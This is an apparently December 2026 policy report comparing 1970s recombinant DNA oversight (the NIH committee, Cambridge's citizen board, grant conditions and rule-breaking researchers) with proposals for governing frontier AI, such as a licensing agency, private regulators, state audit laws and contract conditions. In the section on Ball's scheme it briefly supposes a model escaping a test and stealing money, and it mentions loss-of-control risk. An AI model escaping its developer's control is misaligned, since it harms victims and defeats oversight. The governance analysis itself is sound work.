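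The evidence that the process earned trust is weaker. The biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson took opposite sides on the research, and The Harvard Crimson reports that both praised the board. Biogen opened in Kendall Square in 1983, and about 130 biotech companies now hold permits in Cambridge. The chairman of the city's biosafety committee told Cambridge Day that local oversight helped attract them. He may be right, and it seems clear that the rules didn't drive firms away. But Harvard and MIT were already there, and companies would probably have wanted to be near them under almost any sensible rules.

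### The other towns

Residents of Ann Arbor debated recombinant DNA research before those of Cambridge did. In early 1976, a two-day forum on a proposed laboratory at the University of Michigan drew more than 600 people. Two faculty committees then approved the work almost unanimously, subject to the coming federal rules. Residents also debated local rules in Bloomington, Madison, Princeton, San Diego and Berkeley. The City of Berkeley's ordinance covered hazardous biological research in general, not just recombinant DNA.

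Massachusetts towns copied Cambridge more directly. The City of Waltham (1981) required a safety manual and set up a city committee to review it. In Somerville, 200 people came to a hearing about a planned laboratory, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Somerville Officials Debate DNA Law*, and the mayor circulated a draft law that would have forbidden P3 work, which Cambridge allowed. In all, eight other cities and two states passed laws.

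### What Asilomar left out

Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that the 1975 Asilomar meeting became a template in which experts gather by invitation, decide what the risks are, publish principles, and leave the public and regulators to react. The participants were mainly molecular biologists, and they discussed laboratory safety. The agenda excluded whether anyone should be engineering genes, for what purposes, and for whose profit.

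Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes an evening session at which a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would insist on having a say. By his account, this made the scientists more determined to close ranks. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next morning the participants approved it with about four or five votes against. The new NIH committee adopted it as interim rules the day after. The committee therefore took its first rules from a meeting with almost no outsiders, so the criticism of Asilomar applies to it too. At least one early member, Sidney Udenfriend, who ran a drug company's research institute, wanted to keep outsiders out and predicted "brush fires" if communities helped to decide on biohazards.

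In 2000 many of the original organisers returned to Asilomar with philosophers, lawyers and officials. According to Blue and Hogan, they agreed that the old model was no longer suitable. Views on biotechnology had polarised, assurances about containment had failed to settle the dispute over genetically modified food, and commercial interests had made scientific self-government less credible.

Blue and Hogan think the AI field copied the model anyway. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded by technology entrepreneurs and academics, held an invitation-only conference at the same site. It produced the Asilomar AI principles, 23 voluntary commitments on research, ethics and long-term issues. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so that laboratories and experts could write safety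 protocols. Blue and Hogan make three complaints about this:

- The organisers set the agenda around longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future from catastrophe should be a priority, and so drew attention away from discrimination, surveillance and other harms that AI already causes.
- The public could read the proceedings but had no part in choosing the questions. Prominent critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were absent too.
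- Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting, while wealthy people and institutions with a financial interest in AI led the 2017 one.

Critics of self-policing can quote Paul Berg, who wrote in 2008 that once company scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late" for the Asilomar approach.

At both meetings a small group decided what counted as a risk, and defined it narrowly. The biologists kept to hazards they understood, while the AI conference concentrated on hazards that nobody had yet seen. Blue and Hogan go further and treat the danger from very capable AI as largely a diversion, which is the weakest part of their paper. A public panel might well decide that this danger deserved most of its time. That would be consistent with their complaint about procedure, because the panel would have made the choice instead of a small group.

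### Replies from defenders of the committee

The committee changed after 1975, and by the end of 1978 it had public members and an open procedure for changing its rules. Someone copying it today would copy that version. Critics can answer that the bigger changes came after the disputes in Cambridge and elsewhere, but that is a reason to include the public from the start, which an AI committee could do.

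Defenders can also point out how much the Cambridge board borrowed. The P and EK levels came from the national committee, and the ordinance adopted all of the Guidelines, with additions that the Crimson calls only slightly more stringent. Nine residents could reach a sound judgement in four months partly because specialists had already spent more than a year sorting experiments by hazard. The residents could also question experts on both sides. Park and Thacher, who admired the board, thought it could not have been so critical without dissenting scientists and technicians nearby.

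The board also failed to fix the omission that bothers Blue and Hogan most, because putting ordinary people on a panel doesn't widen its questions if somebody else sets its scope. Sullivan had limited the board to public health, and the board said in its final report that the deeper social and ethical questions were beyond its charge. Park and Thacher regretted that the board never asked who would gain from genetic engineering.

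The hardest objection for AI is that the work can be done outside the city. A city inspector can visit a laboratory and check its air flow, manual and staff records, though Councillor Barbara Ackerman warned that scientists who couldn't work in their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. An AI company can train a model in another state and sell it in Cambridge over the internet, so the city may have nothing to inspect.

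National politics would also get in the way. Park and Thacher report that by 1977, some scientists and drug companies that had opposed legal controls wanted a federal law to protect them from more local restrictions like those in Cambridge. A federal task force agreed that national rules should override local ones, although Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have let communities set stricter rules.

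### What this position would build for AI

Copying the Cambridge arrangement would take more than adding a few members of the public to an expert committee. An elected body would pause a disputed activity and appoint a board of people with no stake in it. The board would have money for its own advisers and access to developers' documents, and it would hear from experts who disagreed with one another. It would then report to the elected body, which could turn the verdict into law. A permanent committee would carry out inspections and hear complaints, and the board would meet again when the technology or its uses changed.

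For frontier models, that body would have to be a state legislature or Congress, because a city has little to withhold. It also could not judge every release. The Cambridge board spent about 100 hours on one question, which is reasonable for deciding whether companies may run a whole class of hazardous experiment but far too slow for each new version of a model. Cities would keep a role where AI is used locally. Aidinoff and Kaiser note that police forces buy commercial facial recognition systems that no regulator has approved, and a council could have a citizens' board review those purchases first, wherever the software was made.

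Blue and Hogan would probably want more than this. They warn that public engagement can become an end in itself, and they call for stronger powers to halt harmful uses and for the public to share in the profits. The AI event that Cambridge Day offers as a modern parallel is modest by either standard. In 2025 the city held a town hall on a future shaped by artificial intelligence. Residents could talk about AI there, as they had about DNA in June 1976, but back then the council followed the talk with a moratorium and a board.

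## The case for a legal regulator or private auditors instead

The Cambridge board could only advise, but the city council it advised had already stopped the research and could turn the advice into law. Some opponents of the committee model think the council's legal power was what mattered. They accept relying on experts, but doubt that an AI company would hold back a valuable product because a panel had voted against it. Many of them want a government agency to license AI models. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes that private bodies compete to certify developers.

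### An FDA for AI

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, proposes an agency with similar authority over frontier AI. Developers would have to test a model and show that it was safe before release, so the agency would not have to prove it dangerous. Inspectors would have full access to the model and could audit the company. After release, the company would have to report harms that its tests had missed, as drug companies report side effects. Javorsky thinks that serious incidents during development may need reporting too.

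Her best example is thalidomide. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, in her first month as an FDA reviewer, received an application to sell this sleeping pill, which was already on the market in dozens of countries. She refused to approve it because she thought the safety data were inadequate. The American licensee visited dozens of times to try to change her mind, and her colleagues criticised her. By 1961 doctors in Europe were reporting severe birth defects, and the drug eventually harmed at least 10,000 children. An advisory committee in Kelsey's place could have published a warning, but the company could still have sold the pill.

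One of the FDA's own advisory committees is a more awkward example. In November 2020 its 11 voting members considered whether a study supported Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. None voted yes, seven voted no and four were uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021, and three of its scientific advisers resigned. A congressional investigation found that the agency had not followed its own procedures and had worked too closely with the manufacturer, Biogen. Advocates of a legal regulator can fairly argue that this shows how weak advice is. But it also shows that an agency with full legal powers can make a bad decision, and the committee's vote gave critics grounds to challenge it.

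Javorsky acknowledges other drawbacks. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly eightyfold. She blames this partly on regulators, who get into trouble for approving a bad drug and so have become less willing to take risks. Industry fees pay for an estimated 47% of the FDA's budget. Small companies often can't afford the approval process and depend on large ones. Most small AI companies already rely on big ones for money and computing power, and expensive licensing would probably increase that reliance.

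A model is also harder to license than a drug, which stays the same after approval. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that developers update their models almost weekly. An agency that examined every update would fall behind, and if it examined only the first version, its approval would soon apply to a model no longer in use. Ball suggests regulating the company instead, including its internal models, research practices and security. An FDA for AI would probably have to work partly in this way.

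By late 2026, requiring AI models to pass a check before release had support in industry and Congress. In June, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) recounts that he wanted qualified third parties to test models above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government would block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

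The bill closest to the FDA model is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before releasing it or substantially changing it. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that might help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The company would generally have to adopt the agency's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so a busy or underfunded agency would have much less control than the FDA has over drugs.

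Anthropic's own draft bill asks for less than Amodei's essay did. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and report imminent danger within 72 hours. Only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, threaten losses above $1 billion or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Unlike Javorsky's proposal, which would make the company prove safety, the draft would make the government prove danger in court. It would probably stop fewer good products, but it would be little help against a model whose dangers nobody had yet measured.

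### Ball's private regulators

Ball objects to a central agency partly because he expects industry to capture it. AI companies know more about their systems than any official does, so a regulator would tend to defer to them. He worries even more that other industries, such as lawyers, hospitals, universities and media companies, could lobby the agency to slow down products that threatened their business. He also doubts that Congress would fund it properly, since the office that enforces export controls on AI chips has long lacked money and modern computers.

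An advisory committee would be less exposed to some of this, because lobbyists gain less by influencing a body that can't forbid anything. Ball doesn't discuss that option. His alternative relies on tort law, which lets people sue for injuries that someone else has wrongfully caused. It would work like this:

1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private regulators that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
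2. Each private regulator publishes its own standards for safety and security. A developer can choose one, and the regulator audits the developer once a year.
3. In return for certification, the developer gets immunity from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses the immunity if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private regulator can also withdraw it if the developer breaks the standards.
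5. The commission periodically audits the private regulators. It can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, and all the developers that regulator certified then lose their immunity.

If a criminal uses a certified developer's model to empty hundreds of bank accounts, the victims can sue the criminal, but they can't sue the developer for ordinary carelessness. They could sue the developer if the model escaped from a test and stole the money on its own, because nobody outside the company had misused it. The developer's immunity also doesn't affect other laws, including those on civil rights and consumer protection.

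Ball defends the immunity by comparing AI to the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because people use telephones for almost everything and no company could pay for all the harm that results. He also thinks it unwise to let juries write the first real safety standards for AI, one unusual case at a time. But he suggests a compromise that would limit the immunity to harms below some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage.

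The fifth rule is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. If developers flocked to the most lenient regulator, all of them could lose their legal protection after a disaster at one. But the threat may not be credible. Ball says that only a few companies build frontier models, so one private regulator might certify most of the industry, and the commission would hesitate to strip all those companies of immunity at once. A private regulator with only three or four possible customers would also find it hard to be strict with any of them. Ball would limit how many of its staff could come from the industry, but the regulator would still depend on developers for its income.

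The scheme also depends on developers fearing lawsuits. A developer that expected to win in court would have little reason to join, and the companies most worth inspecting might stay out. People harmed by misuse of a certified model would also lose a chance of compensation.

Ball's commission would be a standing committee, with members including officials such as the head of the federal standards institute and outsiders chosen by Congress and the president. But it would judge regulators, not AI models, and would have no general power to write rules. The private regulators would do what was the NIH committee's main work, writing standards and deciding hard cases, with few restrictions on how they did it. Ball does not ask them to meet in public or include lay members.

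### RAND's comparison

The dispute depends partly on which earlier technology AI resembles. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with four technologies on four characteristics. "Dual use" here means having both civilian and military uses. The final column, added for this report, gives the likely answers for frontier AI in December 2026.

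| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expensive or difficult to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No | Yes |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, mainly chips |

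The "no" for genetic engineering is debatable. Vermeer describes policy around the time of Asilomar and treats biological weapons separately, but the 1976 NIH Guidelines forbade cloning genes for potent toxins.

Vermeer doesn't think any of the four is a complete guide. He suggests borrowing from nuclear governance for AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment, perhaps with an international agency that would share the benefits. He would leave most decisions about AI with minimal risks to private standards groups, as governments did with the internet. He thinks the genetic engineering model might suit AI that is cheap to develop but dangerous. In that case he favours partnerships in which trusted bodies help researchers agree on norms and write them into guidelines.

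He bases this view on the history of encryption. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption software for about two decades. Determined users abroad got it anyway, American companies lost sales, and the weaker versions made for export left security holes that engineers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of any system that relies on controlling the spread of software, including a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

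By Vermeer's criteria, frontier AI now looks most like nuclear technology. Only a few companies can afford to build it, and Ball describes the chips it needs as among the hardest goods to manufacture. Control over those chips is imperfect. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that a major Nvidia customer helped supply restricted chips to China. Even so, the comparison favours inspectors with legal powers over an advisory panel.

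Most AI that is both cheap and dangerous was at the frontier a year earlier. Ball expects any capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, and people can already run sophisticated models on their own computers. An NIH-style committee would be a poor fit for the people using these models. The biologists submitted their work because they were a small community, they broadly agreed about the risk, and most of them needed NIH money. A stranger adapting a downloaded model has none of those reasons to ask permission. The big developers are at least few enough to bring together. Vermeer doesn't raise this problem, perhaps because he writes about Asilomar and the moratoria rather than the committee itself.

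He also warned in 2024 that a pause in AI research would probably fail because experts disagreed about the risks. There is more agreement now, at least among the people who run AI companies. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that once-abstract risks were now "clearly here". But people can agree that something is dangerous and still disagree about whether the government should be able to stop it.

### Law and pledges in December 2026

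The closest counterpart to the NIH committee in recent American AI legislation was in California's SB 813, a bill sponsored by Fathom, a group where Ball had been a fellow. The version the Assembly committee considered on July 1 would have created a seven-member Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. Two members would have come from AI businesses, one large and one small. The others were an academic expert in AI safety, one representative each of civil society and workers, the attorney general and the president of the state accountancy board. The commission would have written standards for auditors to apply but would not have judged individual models itself. It would have reviewed its standards at least once a year and considered standards submitted by outside experts.

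According to BSA, a software trade association, amendments on August 24 removed the commission and the duty to write state safety standards. BSA welcomed this but still opposed the bill as premature. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, along with a companion law, AB 1405. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports.

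Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. They may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Companies do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which is far less protection than the immunity Ball wanted. The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, and must consult consumer and labour groups "as appropriate". Some of the commission's intended members can therefore comment but not vote.

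AB 1405 covers auditors more generally. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone who audits AI for compliance with California law will have to register from 2029. Auditors can't review their own earlier work and must keep their records for ten years. On September 18 Newsom ordered the agency to move faster, with the criteria for verification organizations due by May 1, 2027. Mondaq's article gives both that date and December 1 as the deadline for opening the register. Newsom also asked experts to recommend stronger measures by November 16, including a government-verified "kill switch" and evaluators stationed inside AI companies.

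California's auditors will check whether a company has the controls it needs to obey state law, but they will have no state standard for what counts as safe. SB 53 of 2025, the main law on frontier models, requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety plans, so even an honest auditor could confirm that a company had followed a weak plan.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, though it does not approve models in advance. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and a separate advisory forum has seats for civil society. A government therefore doesn't necessarily have to choose between advisory bodies and a regulator with legal powers.

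New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, under the supervision of a new state office.

Federal commitments are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners, and MeriTalk notes that the order expressly rules out using the framework for licensing. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord focuses on voluntary steps such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

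| Measure | Date | Power over developers | Standing committee? | Public members or open meetings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Demand documents, test models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, the scientific panel and the advisory forum | Civil society seats on the forum; no general duty to meet in public |
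| California SB 53 | Signed 2025 | Require published safety plans and incident reports | No | No |
| California SB 813 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | None; developers may hire a designated verifier | No, removed from the bill | Working groups only |
| California AB 1405 | Registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 | None; the state can remove auditors from the register | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Require safety plans and incident reports, and seek fines | No, a state office | No |
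| White House executive order | June 2026 | None; developers may offer access | No | No |
| White House accord | September 2026 | None | No | No |

### Why a committee might still come first

Defenders of the committee can argue that the alternatives take longer to set up. NIH set up its committee about ten weeks after Berg's letter. Congress gave the federal government powers over food and drugs in 1906, but it did not require the FDA to review drugs before sale until 1938, after a badly made antibiotic had poisoned more than 100 people. In 1962, after thalidomide, it added the requirement to prove that drugs worked. Even California, which moved quickly for a legislature, will not require AI auditors to register until 2029.

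Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. The November midterms gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The law firm expects bills on frontier safety but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry. Lau and colleagues add that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against even a special House panel on AI, to protect their jurisdictions.

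State laws may not last either. The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and Anthropic's draft would override some of them. Developers want a single set of national rules, much as some scientists and drug companies did in 1977.

Defenders can also argue that licensing agencies and auditors both need standards to enforce. Javorsky's agency would have to decide how safe is safe enough, and Ball would leave that decision to competing companies. The NIH committee spent years turning vague worries into containment levels that a laboratory inspector could check. A federal AI committee could start similar work under existing powers, and a later agency could adopt the results, as the Cambridge ordinance adopted the Guidelines.

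This is a good argument for starting with a committee, but advocates of a legal regulator have reason to distrust it. The NIH committee's offer to review gene therapy prevented the creation of a new agency in the 1980s, which was probably reasonable in that field. If an AI committee had the same effect in 2027, developers could keep releasing models that the committee had advised against.

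## Whether control of funding gives enough reach

A developer could release a model against an AI committee's advice unless the government could withhold something the developer wanted. NIH could make the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's advice nearly binding by withholding research grants, but frontier AI is privately funded. Critics of the committee model conclude that an AI committee wouldn't have the same authority over developers. Defenders reply that drug and biotechnology companies followed the NIH Guidelines voluntarily, and that AI companies want other things from the government, such as contracts.

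### The condition on grants

At first, the Guidelines had a fairly narrow reach. In June 1976, NIH (1976) announced that they governed its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, and that it expected others to adopt them. They had less legal force than regulations, and breaking them was not an offence. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they tended to use "should", although NIH changed some instances to "shall" after a public hearing.

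An interagency committee met in the autumn of 1976, and the other agencies that supported research agreed to make the Guidelines a condition of their funding. The NSF Office of Inspector General (2021) describes an example from the National Science Foundation, which funds research outside medicine. In 1990, someone complained that scientists had given organisms potentially harmful new properties without approval from their local biosafety committee. The scientists' paper thanked the Foundation for its support, which implied that the Foundation's grant conditions covered all the work in the paper.

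According to Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, the original rules bound only research that NIH supported. The more important extension, in place by 1980, covered privately funded work at institutions that received NIH money. It gave universities a reason to watch all their laboratories.

LeRoy Walters, who chaired the committee's gene therapy working group, explains in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that control of funding worked because researchers depended on federal money and knew they could lose it if they broke the Guidelines. But he also shows how quickly industry overtook the federal government in spending on health research. In 1986 the federal government spent $6.8 billion and industry spent $6.2 billion. By 1995 the figures were $13.4 billion and $18.6 billion. In 2000, Walters asked whether bodies like the committee still had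 a role when private investment would clearly outstrip public funding. He thought they did, though he saw good arguments for separating oversight from funding.

A government that refuses to fund research gives up the control that comes with funding. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for a federal bioethics commission, describes how this happened with in vitro fertilisation. Federal rules barred funding for research on it unless an ethics board had reviewed the proposal, and after 1980 there was no board. Private clinics continued the work with money from fees and donations. In 1988 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the government had lost its most direct means of influencing the field. The government is in a similar position with frontier AI.

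### The bills that would have covered everyone

In the spring of 1977, the interagency committee told the health secretary that only a federal law could extend the Guidelines to all recombinant DNA research in the country. Many people in Washington already thought a law was inevitable. Fredrickson counts 12 bills in the Congress of 1977–78. Johnson reports that they ranged from licences for researchers and laboratories to a complete moratorium until the risks had been assessed. In *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*, Latker, who handled patents for the health department, warned universities that the legislation would affect every research plan in the field, even those without federal funding, and that this made it more important to protect confidential information in the government's hands.

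The two bills that got furthest were S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192, its House equivalent. Senator Kennedy introduced S. 1217, based on the administration's proposals, and then rewrote it. Both bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor. In January 1980 Senator Stevenson introduced a much weaker bill requiring people not covered by the Guidelines to tell the government what they were doing. Congress didn't act on that either.

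Several things seem to have stopped the bills. Supporters disagreed about whether a federal law should prevent towns from setting stricter rules. Scientists had been indifferent until February 1977, when NIH invited some of their leaders to read passages from the proposed laws, including those setting heavy penalties. Scientists then lobbied hard, and Cook-Deegan credits Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, with leading the effort. Biologists also increasingly agreed that an accidental disaster was unlikely, partly because they had shown that bacteria exchange genes in nature. The first cloned mammalian genes drew attention to the benefits of the research.

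Cook-Deegan also mentions the committee's new public members as a reason for the loss of momentum. The timing doesn't fit very well, because the health department named them on December 29, 1978, after the bills had stalled. Their arrival may help explain why Congress didn't return to the subject. According to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, later hearings concluded that existing laws were adequate but needed clarifying.

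AI companies can lobby at least as well as microbiologists could, and their critics are just as divided over whether to override state laws. But frontier AI so far has no clear equivalent of the most reassuring cause, which was evidence that the danger was small.

### Why companies complied anyway

By 1982, according to Johnson, most of industry had decided to follow the Guidelines voluntarily. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly sent proposals to the committee, which also wrote safety guidance for growing engineered organisms on a large scale. Walters calls this a quasi-regulatory role. NIH director Fredrickson encouraged the members to accept it until agencies like the FDA could build their own expertise. The Guidelines published in the Federal Register (1994) still have a separate section on voluntary compliance.

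There is less evidence about the companies' motives, but they had several good reasons to follow the Guidelines. The most important was probably that they needed the FDA's approval to sell their products. When NIH released the revised Guidelines in December 1978, the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked regulatory agencies to use their existing powers to extend the rules to private research. The FDA announced that it intended to propose regulations. A company that ignored the Guidelines would have risked its standing with the agency that later decided whether it could sell its insulin.

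Companies also had to consider lawsuits. If a worker fell ill, a jury would want to know why the company had ignored the government's published precautions. Some towns had made the Guidelines compulsory, and a company that refused to follow them elsewhere would have given residents there good reason to ask for a similar law.

Compliance was also getting easier. In 1981 NIH exempted most experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, the strain used in about 80% of studies. And the committee could help a company by endorsing its plans. Fredrickson was later pleased that it had helped prevent delays in moving from the laboratory to the factory.

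AI developers share some of these motives, including the fear of lawsuits and of differing state laws. But they don't need a federal licence to sell a chatbot, so ignoring a committee's advice wouldn't put a future approval at risk. An AI committee's advice would probably also become more demanding as models became more capable, whereas the biotechnology companies complied with rules that were being loosened. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence of how AI companies would respond.

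### What happened to researchers who broke the rules

The first serious test came at the University of California, San Francisco, during a race to clone the insulin gene. Cloning a gene requires a vector, usually a plasmid, to carry it into bacteria. In January 1977 the committee provisionally approved a new vector, pBR322, but wanted more data, and nobody could use it until the NIH director certified it. The news reached San Francisco by telephone. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, apparently took approval to mean permission and used the vector to clone the rat insulin gene. His colleague Peter Seeburg used it to clone the rat growth hormone gene.

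On February 4 the team learned that NIH had not certified the vector, but until at least March 3 it kept working with the bacteria it had already made. William Rutter, the department head, then telephoned DeWitt Stetten, the NIH deputy director and chair of the committee. Rutter later testified that the two decided against a formal disclosure. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 19 and repeated the work with a different vector, which NIH certified in April. In May the laboratory announced its success without mentioning the violation.

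The NIH office that administered the Guidelines apparently didn't find out about the violation until September, when a reporter from *Science* called to ask about it. A Senate hearing followed, and NIH and the university both investigated and decided on "no further action". The violation had been harmless, since tests completed in May showed that pBR322 was among the safest vectors available when used in weakened bacteria. But in 1995 a federal judge found that the researchers had kept using the plasmid after learning that NIH had not certified it. The finding was part of a ruling in a patent case, which the university appealed.

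NIH was much harder on Charles Thomas, a Harvard professor who had helped write the Guidelines but thought the dangers were imaginary. Dahl (1977) reported in *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form* that the agency was withholding his money because he had not had his laboratory certified. The Environmental Defense Fund had learned through a freedom of information request that NIH had no agreement covering his work. The agency froze his recombinant DNA grants for five months. According to Cook-Deegan, the investigations concluded that he had never broken the safety rules and that he, Harvard and NIH shared the blame for the missing paperwork.

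The most serious case involved Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles. In May 1979 he asked the university's human-subjects committee for permission to try gene therapy. In July 1980, while the committee was still undecided, he treated two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He took out some of their blood-forming cells, exposed them to recombinant DNA and put them back. He had told the Israeli reviewers and both patients that he wouldn't use recombinant DNA. The Los Angeles committee rejected his proposal the day after he finished treating the Italian patient.

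Cline had paid for the experiments with non-federal money that the university administered, though NIH funds had supported the early stages. The institution-wide rule applied either way. The Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982) sets out what NIH did:

- It withheld $162,283, the continuation funding for one of his grants.
- It required its own approval for any new study he did on human subjects and for any project covered by the Guidelines.
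- It sent the investigators' report to the NIH institutes already funding him, and to the panels that would judge his future applications.

Cline complained that the university's review had been slow and lacked expertise. The board accepted that this might have been one reason he went ahead, but it did not accept it as an excuse and upheld the penalties in August 1982. Cline had also resigned as head of his department. Cook-Deegan calls the punishment "swift and fair", although NIH took 18 months after the treatments to withhold the money. He thinks the damage to Cline's reputation mattered most.

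These cases suggest that withholding money works well against academics whose careers depend on grants and on the good opinion of the people who award them. They give less reason to trust that a funder will detect violations. Cook-Deegan knew of only two real violations by federally funded researchers, but NIH's staff learned of one from a journalist and began to pursue the other because of rumours among blood specialists. A developer's breach of an AI committee's rules might be harder to discover, since far fewer outsiders would know what a company was doing with an unreleased model.

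In 1981 David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Baltimore was one of the scientists who had called for the 1974 moratorium. The committee eventually voted 17 to 3 to keep the Guidelines compulsory for institutions that took NIH money. Its members had relaxed most of the rules by then but still wanted some way to enforce the rest.

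### DNA made to order

Biosecurity policy still relies heavily on grant conditions. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments on pathogens until the government had a new policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order also asked officials for a strategy, including legislative proposals, to deal with research without federal funding.

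Control of funding also gives limited reach over companies that make DNA to order. Some of these companies screen orders, checking the customer and the requested sequence so that nobody can buy the genome of a dangerous virus. The government can require the researchers it funds to buy only from suppliers that screen. But it can't use a grant condition on a private company or on customers who pay with their own money, so a supplier that doesn't screen can still sell to those customers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own benchtop machines.

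This is the case for a law, which would require every supplier to screen orders, whoever the buyer is. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces how screening in the United States has moved from voluntary practice towards executive and legislative action. She lists limits on jurisdiction and gridlock in Congress among the obstacles. Unlike most biologists in 1977, the industry supports legal requirements, perhaps because companies that already pay for screening want their competitors to pay for it too.

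Hopkins also recommends using the government's purchasing power, which has an advantage over grant conditions because it acts on the supplier. A company that starts screening to win federal orders may find it easier to screen all its orders. She suggests that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening to other countries in the same way. The idea suits AI fairly well, because there are only a few frontier developers and they sell much the same models to everyone.

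### What the government could withhold from AI developers

The government can offer or withhold at least five things that might persuade a developer to submit its models to a committee. The reach and force given for each in this table are estimates.

| What it could withhold | Leading developers it would reach | Likely force | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Hardly any; mainly universities | Strong for academics, negligible for large companies | No |
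| Federal contracts | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI; Meta probably less | Moderate | Probably not, if the condition covers only what the government buys |
| Time on public computers | Hardly any; mainly universities and small companies | Weak | No |
| Security clearances | Companies that want classified work | Moderate for defence business, weak otherwise | Probably not |
| Protection from lawsuits | Potentially all of them | Possibly strong | Yes |

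Grants would let a committee oversee university research on AI much as NIH oversaw biology. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review already works this way on a small scale, because the university's AI grant programme doesn't release money until researchers have completed the review. A federal version could copy NIH's institution-wide rule and also cover privately funded projects at any university that takes its grants. But it wouldn't cover the companies that build the most capable models.

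Government contracts are the closest equivalent to NIH funding for companies. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The simplest condition would require a committee to review any model the government bought. A stronger condition would follow NIH's example and cover all of a company's frontier models, whoever the customer was. A company might challenge that in court, since the government would be setting terms for products it wasn't buying.

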